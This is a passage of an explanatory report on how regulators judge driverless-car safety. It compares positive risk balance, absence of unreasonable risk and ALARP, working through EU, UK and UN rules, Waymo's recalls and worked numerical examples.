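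| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers |

The EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), requires a manufacturer to show that its vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", a term from a different family of criteria. But the regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle, which makes the requirement a version of PRB. Although the definition does not mention careful driving, an annex requires the manufacturer to set its own acceptance criteria taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art, where such information is available.

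German law is less consistent, although PRB is a German idea. Nolte and colleagues found that one passage of the AFGBV lets a vehicle operate if it does not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic, while another requires tests to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would satisfy only the first. Other passages require the authorities to revoke a permit if dangers to life and limb cannot be ruled out. If a court read those words literally, no vehicle in open traffic could keep its permit.

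The UK Act states its aim more clearly. A vehicle travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, which the transport secretary must set in a statement of safety principles. The principles must ensure safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". When Nolte and colleagues reviewed the Act in early 2025, they knew of no detailed regulations to implement it. At that stage, the law described a good driver but did not specify a rate of harm that developers could use for comparison.

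The choice of benchmark driver can decide whether a fleet passes. The average rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Koopman and Widen mention that policymakers may decide to exclude drunk drivers and use an unimpaired driver as the benchmark. About three in ten US road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles, excluding those miles and deaths lowers the rate to about 0.77. A fleet with a true rate of 0.8 would then be 27% better than the average driver but slightly worse than the unimpaired one.

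That calculation makes the benchmark slightly too strict for the fleet. Drunk drivers also kill people in other cars, and a robotaxi shares the road with them just as a sober driver does. A fair benchmark would leave out the deaths that drunk drivers cause in their own share of the miles, but keep the risk they impose on everyone else. It would fall between 0.77 and 1.09.

A careful and competent driver should do better still, but no country publishes a death rate for such drivers. Police record whether a driver was drunk much more reliably than whether the driver was generally careful. Regulators can instead describe what a good driver would achieve in particular situations. Under the EU regulation, for example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden until late, the vehicle must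 slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

Researchers are trying to extend this to ordinary driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record how well they drive. Researchers then work out mathematical limits for acceptable behaviour, such as the distance to keep from the car in front. They have so far tried the method only on following other cars on highways, and extending it to the many situations and driving cultures of Europe would take much more work. The tests would also assess competence rather than measure a crash rate, and a system could pass them all and still do badly in situations nobody thought to test.

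Replacing average drivers with a system that is slightly safer than average reduces deaths, but a sober, attentive person who gives up driving to use that system may face more risk.

### One death in ten million hours

A footnote in the EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an example, though the figure is often taken to be a limit. The European Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, and calls it an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle brings no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

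At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US benchmark is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours. The European benchmark is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate.

European roads are safer to begin with, so the EU figure of one death in ten million hours does not necessarily mean that the EU expects machines to be almost three times as safe as people. Koopman and Widen give a British rate of one death per 192 million miles, which at 25 mph is about 1.3 deaths in ten million hours. A vehicle that met the EU figure would be only about a quarter safer than existing British traffic. The comparison also depends on the assumed speed. The EU figure allows 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 mph but only 0.2 at 50 mph, so it is twice as demanding per mile for a motorway lorry as for a city taxi.

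The figure would be hard to check. The EU's small-series scheme has limited companies to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles operated twelve hours a day and exactly met the figure, they would cause about two deaths every three years. A year without a death would not be surprising for a vehicle type that met the figure, or even for one twice as dangerous.

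*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left the footnote and the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the European Commission is lifting the limit on numbers. Parking systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid *all* collisions with people or obstacles that enter their path. At such speeds, regulators can require close to zero collisions without making the vehicle useless.

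### Turning the principle into a procedure

BMW researchers have worked out how a manufacturer could apply positive risk balance from the first design through the years after a car goes on sale. They took a framework called PrOACT-URL from the European Medicines Agency, because drug companies also have to weigh benefits against risks before they have much evidence from ordinary use. The framework is named after its eight steps: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. The manufacturer carries out the first six, and the regulator then decides how much risk to tolerate and whether the decision fits with earlier ones.

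Their example is a system that drives a car on German motorways at up to 130 km/h and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The researchers begin by choosing which human crashes to count. They exclude crashes on city streets, where the system never drives, but include motorway crashes at 180 km/h, even though the system never drives that fast. The system may save lives by staying within 130 km/h, and a benchmark without high-speed crashes would leave out that benefit. Likewise, a system that never changes lanes should get credit for the lane-change crashes it avoids.

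A fair comparison with human drivers matches the circumstances in which people have to drive, such as the road and the weather, but not the choices they make there. Circumstances and choices are sometimes hard to separate. If the system does not operate in heavy snow and its owner drives instead, crashes in snow should stay out of the comparison because they still happen. If the owner stays at home, the system has arguably prevented those crashes.

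Next comes the human safety level, which the researchers express as the average distance between two crashes of a given severity:

distance = kilometres driven per year ÷ crashes per year

The distance driven between fatal crashes involving a passenger car on German motorways varied from year to year, ranging from 591 to 782 million kilometres over five years. Two companies with identical systems could therefore face quite different targets if they started work in different years. The researchers instead set the target at the five-year average plus two standard deviations. If the average were 690 million kilometres and the standard deviation 70 million, the target would be 830 million, about 20% above the average. They recommend a further safety factor for uncertainty about the system, and mention that drug regulators sometimes use a factor of ten.

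The margin protects against setting the benchmark too low, but it depends on how much the death rate varies from year to year, which has little to do with how much safer people want the cars to be. It would require a larger improvement in a small country than in a big one with the same average rate, because the small country has fewer motorway deaths and so its rate varies more.

The developers then divide the target among driving situations, for example by setting a maximum number of crashes per hour of lane changes. They check each part in simulation, on test tracks and later on public roads.

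Before launch, simulation has to provide most of the evidence about crashes. The researchers imagined a manufacturer that sells 5,000 cars a year, each of which drives itself for 5,000 kilometres a year. After five years the fleet would have covered about 310 million kilometres. At the human crash rate, it would have had around 280 collisions, including 33 with injuries. But fatal motorway crashes are on average about twice that distance apart, so the company would still have almost no direct evidence about deaths.

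The simulation runs a model of a human driver and a model of the system through the same kinds of traffic many times. In a trial, an invented system had 57% fewer collisions when another car cut in, but only 11.5% fewer when passing a motorway entrance. It did worse in some other situations. If it reached its limits and the driver did not respond, it braked to a stop in its lane, and other cars sometimes ran into it. The researchers calculate the balance by multiplying the change in each situation by how often that situation occurs, then adding up the gains and losses.

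The losses are harder to estimate. Police statistics show how often people crash into the car in front, but not how often a new system will stop in a motorway lane. The manufacturer has to estimate that from its knowledge of its own system. Suppose it expects the system to prevent 20 crashes per billion kilometres and the system's emergency stops to cause 5. If the system makes these stops four times as often as expected, they will cause 20 crashes and the net benefit will be zero. The result also depends on the model of the human driver, which has to reproduce everyday driving and emergency reactions. If the simulated human reacts too slowly, the system will look better than it is.

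For these reasons, a simulated risk balance can support a decision to launch but cannot replace crash data from the road. BMW's procedure allows for this by monitoring the cars after launch and returning to the earlier steps if the results differ from the forecast.

### Old cars, unreported crashes and the risk subsidy

A company that has crash data may still compare its new cars with much older ones. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car with advanced safety equipment on empty city streets in fair weather. The average human driver in the comparison has a 12-year-old car with fewer safety features, and also drives in snow, at twilight and on dangerous secondary roads. Even on the same roads in the same weather, newer cars protect their occupants better in a crash, so some of the advantage would remain if a person drove the new car.

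Differences in crash reporting can have the opposite effect. US operators of driverless cars have to report even minor collisions, while two private motorists may settle a scratched bumper between themselves. If police recorded only half of the minor crashes involving human drivers, a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would appear to have twice as many minor crashes. Deaths hardly ever go unrecorded, so the problem is worst for minor crashes, which are also the ones a new fleet accumulates fastest. Researchers can reduce the bias by counting only crashes serious enough to be recorded in both groups, such as those in which an airbag inflates, but then they need more miles.

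Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where safety equipment hides the harm that automation does. Their example involves automatic emergency braking. Suppose the average car on the road has a death rate of 1.0, and a new car with emergency braking has a rate of 0.8 when a person drives it and 0.9 when the computer drives it. The company can truthfully claim that its automated cars are 10% safer than average, but the braking system accounts for the whole improvement, and switching on the computer driver raises the car's death rate by 12.5%.

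According to Koopman and Widen, a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall found that early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. The cars still seemed much safer than the US fleet as a whole, which had less safety equipment on average. The feature required constant human supervision, so the result is weak evidence about driverless cars, but comparing those with the whole fleet could also mislead people about their safety.

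The right benchmark depends on the decision. Someone who gives up an old car for robotaxis lowers their risk from 1.0 to 0.9. But if a regulator allows the computer driver in cars that already have emergency braking, the risk rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The regulator could save more lives by requiring emergency braking and leaving people to drive. A company that attributes the whole drop from 1.0 to 0.9 to automation is therefore making a misleading claim, even if its crash figures are correct.

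Some definitions of PRB avoid the problem. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* compares the ADS with a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, which would also have emergency braking. This comparison is the better test of what automation contributes. The average car will gradually approach that benchmark as older cars disappear, so the advantage of a company that relies on a risk subsidy will shrink even if its own cars don't change.

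### Is human driving too low a bar?

An obvious objection to PRB is that people drive badly. If every US car in 2013 had been driven by a system 10% safer than human drivers, about 29,400 people would still have died. No regulator would license a new medicine or airliner that killed that many people, and it seems strange to excuse a machine for doing so because the human benchmark includes drunk drivers. The public may also want cars to be much safer than that. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which respondents would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars about a hundred times as safe.

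The usual reply is that PRB is only a criterion for when a system may start operating, and meeting it does not entitle the maker to stop improving the system. Waiting for a much better system can lead to more deaths, as Kalra and Groves argued. The German commission combined its low entry condition with demands for further progress. Its rule 2 sets the goal of no harm at all, and its rule 11 obliges manufacturers to keep improving their systems, including those in cars already delivered, where technologically possible and reasonable.

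The reply is convincing only if somebody enforces those further demands, because the inequality sets no deadline for improvement. Regulators could lower the permitted rate on a schedule, or use the safest automated fleet as the benchmark, as GAMAB would require.

Even a benchmark taken from human driving needs updating. In 2021, US drivers had a rate of 1.38 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet with a rate of 1.2 would have been 13% safer. By 2025 the human rate had fallen to about 1.10, and the same fleet, with no change in its own performance, would have been 9% more dangerous. A regulator who licensed the fleet in 2021 and never updated the benchmark would be allowing it to make the roads more dangerous.

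It also makes practical sense to require more than a tiny improvement at the start. The benchmark, the simulation and the estimate of new risks may each be wrong by 10% or more, so a system that appears 10% safer could easily be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. A margin for these errors is consistent with PRB because the margin is meant to make the reduction in harm likely to be real. Requiring cars to be a hundred times safer goes far beyond that and needs another justification.

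Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient, because total risk does not show who dies or whether the car was breaking traffic rules.

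## Unreasonable risk and the distribution of harm

A driverless fleet can lower total deaths while raising the risk to some road users. Suppose human drivers cause 0.85 deaths of vehicle occupants and 0.24 deaths of pedestrians and cyclists per 100 million miles, while the driverless fleet causes 0.5 and 0.3. The total falls from 1.09 to 0.8, so the fleet has a positive risk balance, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists rises by a quarter. A regulator can still reject the fleet under the criterion of absence of unreasonable risk, which applies to each hazard and each group of people as well as to the total.

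### Hazard by hazard

ISO 26262, the vehicle-electronics standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Loba and colleagues quote its definition of an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition contains no number. In practice, engineers assess hazards one at a time, so excellent steering does not make up for brakes that might fail on a motorway. They rate each hazardous event by its severity, by exposure, and by how easily the people involved could avoid the harm, and worse ratings require stricter development and testing.

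ISO 21448 extends this work to hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Nolte and colleagues explain that these hazards occur either because developers specified the wrong behaviour or overlooked a situation, or because the system cannot do what they specified. For example, a car may have no rule for a school bus that stops on the far side of the road, or it may have the rule but be unable to make out the bus's flashing lights with its cameras against a low sun.

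US regulators also use the term "unreasonable risk" when they enforce the law. According to Koopman and Widen, regulators consider how useful the product is, how many people it exposes, and how severe and how likely the harm is. They also consider the state of the art, alternative designs, and whether the maker could feasibly eliminate the risk. NHTSA normally applies these factors to one feature of a vehicle, through a recall, after the vehicle is on the road. Banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would go far beyond the agency's usual practice.

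### UN Regulation 157 and the global rules of 2026

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The regulation also forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so a manufacturer cannot offset one such collision against a thousand that its cars avoided.

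Whether a collision was preventable depends on what a competent driver could have done. Suppose another car cuts in, travelling 10 metres per second slower. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs a gap of 18.7 metres:

10 × 1.2 + 10² / (2 × 7.5) = 18.7

If the other car cuts in 25 metres ahead, a collision counts as preventable. At 15 metres it does not, although a computer that reacts in half a second needs only 11.7 metres to avoid it. Nolte and colleagues note that the regulation expects automated systems to prevent only some of the collisions that a competent driver could not. Whether a collision counts as preventable depends heavily on the driver's assumed reaction time. If the regulator expected a competent driver to react in 0.8 seconds, the collision at 15 metres would count as preventable too.

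Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared validation method. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* lists a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries with different systems, such as the United States, can write into their own law.

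The proposed technical regulation, which UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to show, with a safety case and a safety management system, that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It also requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after launch. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft also required a system to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

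Much will depend on how authorities interpret "unreasonable". *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, proposes that a shortcoming should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the declared ODD make it one. That wording leaves out how easily the maker could fix the shortcoming, which US regulators consider.

### One requirement or two?

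The January draft treats unreasonable risk and the human benchmark as separate conditions, but not everyone does. Under a definition like the one in Regulation 157, absence of unreasonable risk is little more than a strict form of PRB. If the term instead covers every hazard, PRB can be part of it, since a fleet that killed more people than human drivers do would surely pose an unreasonable risk.

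Others regard the two criteria as independent, because a fleet can pass either one and fail the other. The fleet that keeps hitting children at school buses fails only on that hazard. Another fleet might have 200 hazards that each cause 0.006 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers could judge each one tolerable, yet together they would cause 1.2 deaths over the same distance, more than the human rate of 1.09.

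Favaro's *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"* (2021) attributes part of the dispute to people misunderstanding each other because they don't distinguish between two interpretations of "positive risk balance". Favaro concludes that the two interpretations can complement each other, that developers can also consider them independently, and that safety guidelines can include both without prescribing either. That may settle the terminology, but the example of the 200 hazards gives a practical reason to check the total risk as well as each hazard.

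### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen make the best-developed case against relying on the total. Their argument has five premises.

1. An acceptable fleet must cause less harm overall than human drivers would in comparable conditions.
2. A fleet can do so and still increase the risk to a vulnerable group.
3. It can do so while driving in ways that would be negligent in a human.
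4. It can do so while hurting people through a defect that its maker could fix at reasonable cost.
5. The public, the courts and regulators will not excuse any of these three things because the total has fallen.

A lower total is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Someone who expects the technology to improve quickly could reject the first premise and accept extra deaths now in return for fewer later. The next three premises are hard to deny because they only describe what a total can fail to show, and most of the disagreement is about the fifth.

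On risk transfer, Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 report for the European Commission that recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if harm falls overall. Their own list of groups to protect includes road workers, children, cyclists and people with darker skin. They would also limit what a car may do in an emergency. Once the car predicts that it will hit somebody, it may try to reduce the harm, but it may not steer into a person who was not already in danger. For example, it could not swerve away from a tree to save several passengers if that would kill one pedestrian. They accept that this rule will not always minimise deaths.

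Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while its owner sleeps inside. A human driver who did this would probably be liable, and a court would not excuse the driver for having saved a thousand other people. Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer to be liable for the computer driver's negligence under the same standard. They also want the fleet to do better than human drivers both in crashes where it is to blame and in crashes overall, so that a company cannot improve its record by blaming others.

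Much of the fifth premise is a prediction about what people will accept, and people can be wrong to object. The legal point is stronger, but it isn't enough to justify a ban. A court decides who is liable for one death, while a regulator decides whether thousands of cars may drive. Hospitals pay damages for negligent operations and still perform surgery. Negligent driving by a machine is a strong reason to make the company pay damages and correct the software, but a weaker reason to prefer human drivers who kill more people.

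The hypothetical cases that Koopman and Widen discuss help to separate these objections. They take the third from the researcher Noah Goodall.

| Case | Is a group worse off? | Would a human be negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| All road deaths fall by 50%, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus | Yes | Usually |
| Pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but a car rolling through a stop sign causes every one that remains | No | Yes |
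| 1,000 fewer car occupants die, but 100 more pedestrians do | Yes | Not necessarily |

At the 2013 level, the first fleet would kill about 16,400 children a year at school buses. Almost anyone would reject that fleet, but the case raises every objection at once, so one cannot tell from their reaction which objection matters. In the stop-sign case, pedestrians are ten times safer than before. If nobody could correct the fault, pedestrians would have little reason to want human drivers back. The case is disturbing mainly because a company can make a car stop at a stop sign. Tesla did so in 2022, when it recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose software let them roll through stop signs.

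Goodall's case is harder because the extra pedestrian deaths may not come from a fixable mistake. Rejecting the fleet would prevent 100 pedestrian deaths but lead to 1,000 more deaths among car occupants.

### The lives that a refusal costs

If a regulator refuses the fleet, nobody will ever be able to identify those 1,000 people, but they are as real as the 100 pedestrians. This is the most serious reply to Koopman and Widen, and some doctors already make a version of it. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's crash data and then argued for wider adoption as an urgent medical matter.

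The size of the loss depends on how much driving a refusal prevents. If a fleet with 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles replaced all US drivers, whose rate is 1.09, suspending it would cause about 720 additional deaths a month. Suspending a small fleet long enough for human drivers to take over 10 million of its miles would cause about 0.03. A regulator can therefore justify stopping a small fleet over a suspicious fault, but would need much stronger grounds to stop a national one.

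The reply also assumes that the regulator knows how many lives the fleet saves. Koopman and Widen point out that a company cannot measure its effect on deaths in the first years of service, while a specific fault may already be on video. Regulators also seldom have to choose between accepting a fleet as it is and banning it, because they can demand a repair or keep the cars off one kind of road until the company has made one. Insisting on such a remedy when it is available leads to few additional deaths. If there is no such remedy, as may be true in Goodall's case, the number of lives saved should count for much more than it does in Koopman and Widen's argument.

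### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while the sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off.

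Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's safety board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

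None of the incidents behind the recall involved a collision, so they would not add to the harm counted in a risk balance. Using absence of unreasonable risk as the criterion, NHTSA was able to treat the behaviour as a defect before it hurt a child.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin's school officials knew of at least three more cases after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. In response to a query from the car, a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No" when asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Waymo would have looked fairly good in a comparison with the human drivers on that street,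 but the NTSB is looking for causes that somebody can correct, and the cause here included the remote assistant's error.

### California's freeway order

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

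On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The company says it has cut injury crashes by 82% compared with human drivers, but the DMV based its order on the cars' repeated entries into construction zones.

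In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), a DMV spokesperson stressed that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. This is the best argument for the order. After one failed repair, the regulator had less reason to trust that the company understood the fault. The people in danger were also road workers, who benefit little when passengers travel more safely.

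The DMV's order may also shift a little risk from construction workers to passengers, because some passengers will take surface streets, where crashes are generally more frequent per mile, and others will ride with human drivers. That tradeoff seems reasonable while the fleet is small, especially as Waymo can still drive on city streets and can regain the freeways by showing that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

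### When every car makes the same mistake

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. If one driver misses a line of cones, that hardly changes the chance that another will, although ice or a badly designed junction can cause many drivers to make mistakes at once. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so the seven cars that entered the work zones on 18 May were closer to repeating one mistake than to making seven unrelated ones.

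Shared faults can make a fleet's record understate its risk. Suppose human drivers in a region cause an average of ten deaths a year through unconnected mistakes. The yearly count would exceed 20 by chance only about once in 600 years. A driverless fleet then replaces them and causes an average of five such deaths a year, but each year there is also a 2% chance that a faulty update kills 250 people before the company can withdraw it. The fleet's long-run average is also ten deaths a year, but it has an 82% chance of getting through its first decade without a faulty update, in which case it would appear to be twice as safe as the human drivers.

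Koopman and Widen warn that failures affecting many cars at once could invalidate forecasts that treat failures as random and independent. A bad update, a power cut that disables traffic lights, or an overloaded mobile network could affect hundreds of cars at the same moment. A regulator has reason to act on a fault after a handful of incidents, because every other car with the same software may repeat it.

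Shared software also makes repairs much faster. Waymo replaced the faulty school-bus software across its whole fleet in twelve days, whereas the five other drivers who passed the bus in Austin would each have to learn separately to stop.

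## ALARP and fixed numerical limits

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires a fleet's owner to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The owner must therefore make a cheap safety improvement even if the fleet is already far safer than human drivers and has no single hazard that anyone would call unreasonable. A fixed numerical limit caps the risk regardless of cost. British safety regulators combine the two, and other industries derive their own fixed limits in quite different ways.

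### Edwards and the burden of proof

ALARP grew out of English mining law. A miner called Edwards died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

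In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith said it covers less than everything physically possible. A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith expected owners to do this weighing before an accident. The Board lost because it had not shown that securing the mine road would have been out of proportion to the danger.

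Parliament later applied the same idea to almost all work. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (1974), an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This reverses the usual burden of proof in criminal trials, and an MP soon asked the government to change it. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. He said in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) that employers cannot do their duty without first considering which precautions are practicable. Crown Courts later disagreed about the reversed burden. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, the Court of Appeal settled the matter in 2002 when it upheld section 40 in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*.

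Suppose a robotaxi kills a cyclist whom an extra camera would have detected. Under this rule, the company would have to prove that the camera was not worth buying, rather than the prosecutor having to prove that it was. This is reasonable, since the company knows what the camera costs and how the software would have used it.

### Three regions of risk

A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station led Britain to attach numbers to this principle. According to the text that ONR publishes, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, complained that the public had too little information to judge nuclear safety, and wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so for nuclear power, and in 2001 its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to all industries. At the launch, the chair of HSE's parent commission said that risks "cannot,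 and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

| Region | A person's risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, or intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
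| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". The lower boundary comes from a comparison with the everyday risk of death. Averaged over a lifetime, people have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year from all causes, so an extra one in a million is tiny. HSE calls all these figures guidelines and allows exceptions, such as for emergency crews who briefly enter great danger to save lives.

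The upper limits rarely make a difference. Even in construction, only about 1 British worker in 21,000 died on the job in 1999/2000. American roads are more dangerous, with 10.35 traffic deaths per 100,000 residents in 2013, or about 1 in 9,700, just over the British limit for the public. HSE wrote that limit for risks from work, and people partly choose the risks of driving, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States at 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk would fall to about 1 in 53,000, well inside the tolerable region. To make the risk broadly acceptable, the cars would have to be about a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is also roughly what respondents wanted in the 2018 survey that Koopman and Widen cite.

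HSE built the framework from three simpler criteria because each has a weakness when used alone. A limit that protects everyone equally can lead regulators to spend huge sums on unlikely worst cases. Comparing only costs and benefits sets no limit on the risk that one person may have to bear. Requiring everyone to use the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. The combined framework relies mostly on the limit for the highest risks and gives more weight to costs and benefits as the risk falls.

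Inspectors expect a company to follow good practice, meaning the precautions already established in its industry, and the company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify omitting them. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if somebody will use the machine for only a minute. Calculations matter mainly where good practice does not exist or has become outdated, as is often the case with a new technology.

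### Where ALARP demands more than PRB

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, puts the test for leaving out a measure in one line:

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

The factor biases the decision towards safety. With a factor of 1, a company could refuse any measure that cost more than the value of its benefits, but with a factor of 3 the cost would have to be more than three times that value. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb that go back to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

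Suppose a driverless fleet covers 600 million miles a year at 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The expected toll is 1.2 deaths a year, while human drivers at the benchmark rate would cause about 6.5 over the same distance. The company learns of a new sensor that would halve the fleet's death rate and so save 0.6 lives a year. At 13 million dollars per death averted, which is close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth 7.8 million dollars a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must fit the sensor unless it costs more than 23.4 million dollars a year:

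0.6 × 13 million × 3 = 23.4 million

PRB requires nothing more of this company because its fleet is already 82% safer than human drivers. The ALARP calculation does not use the human death rate.

The example combines an American value with a British factor. US agencies normally compare costs with benefits directly, which would lower the ceiling to $7.8 million. Britain values preventing a death at much less, about £2 million, so a British regulator using a factor of 3 would require spending of only about £3.6 million.

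HSE also restricts what counts as a cost. The company may include installation, maintenance and lost productivity, but not the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do. It must also subtract any savings. If the sensor costs 26 million dollars a year but prevents 4 million dollars of damage to the company's cars, the net cost is 22 million and the company must buy it. It cannot refuse because it is short of money, since otherwise a struggling firm could run more dangerous cars than a rich one.

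The obligation weakens as the fleet gets safer. After the sensor has cut deaths to 0.6 a year, another measure that halves the risk would save only 0.3, and the ceiling drops to 11.7 million dollars. But the obligation grows with the size of the fleet, which matters for software because it costs about as much to write for a thousand cars as for a million. If a software improvement halved the original death rate for 50 million dollars a year, its cost would be grossly disproportionate for this fleet. For a fleet ten times as large, the ceiling would be 234 million dollars, and the company would have to develop the improvement.

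PRB can also be stricter than ALARP. British drivers cause about 0.52 deaths per 100 million miles. A British fleet with a rate of 0.6 fails PRB but could pass ALARP if nobody knew of any further improvement at a reasonable cost.

An ALARP calculation can leave out deaths caused by people switching from a product to a more dangerous alternative. Suppose the company spends the full 23.4 million dollars and passes it on to passengers, at about 4 cents a mile. If the higher fares send a tenth of the fleet's miles back to human drivers, the extra deaths on those miles cancel out the 0.6 lives that the sensor saves. HSE considered a similar case, in which a railway raises its fares and some passengers drive instead. It concluded that the railway need not take this into account, because the railway cannot control or predict how people will travel, but that the government properly could. A regulator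 of driverless cars therefore has a reason to consider effects that each company may leave out of its own calculation.

### How other industries set fixed limits

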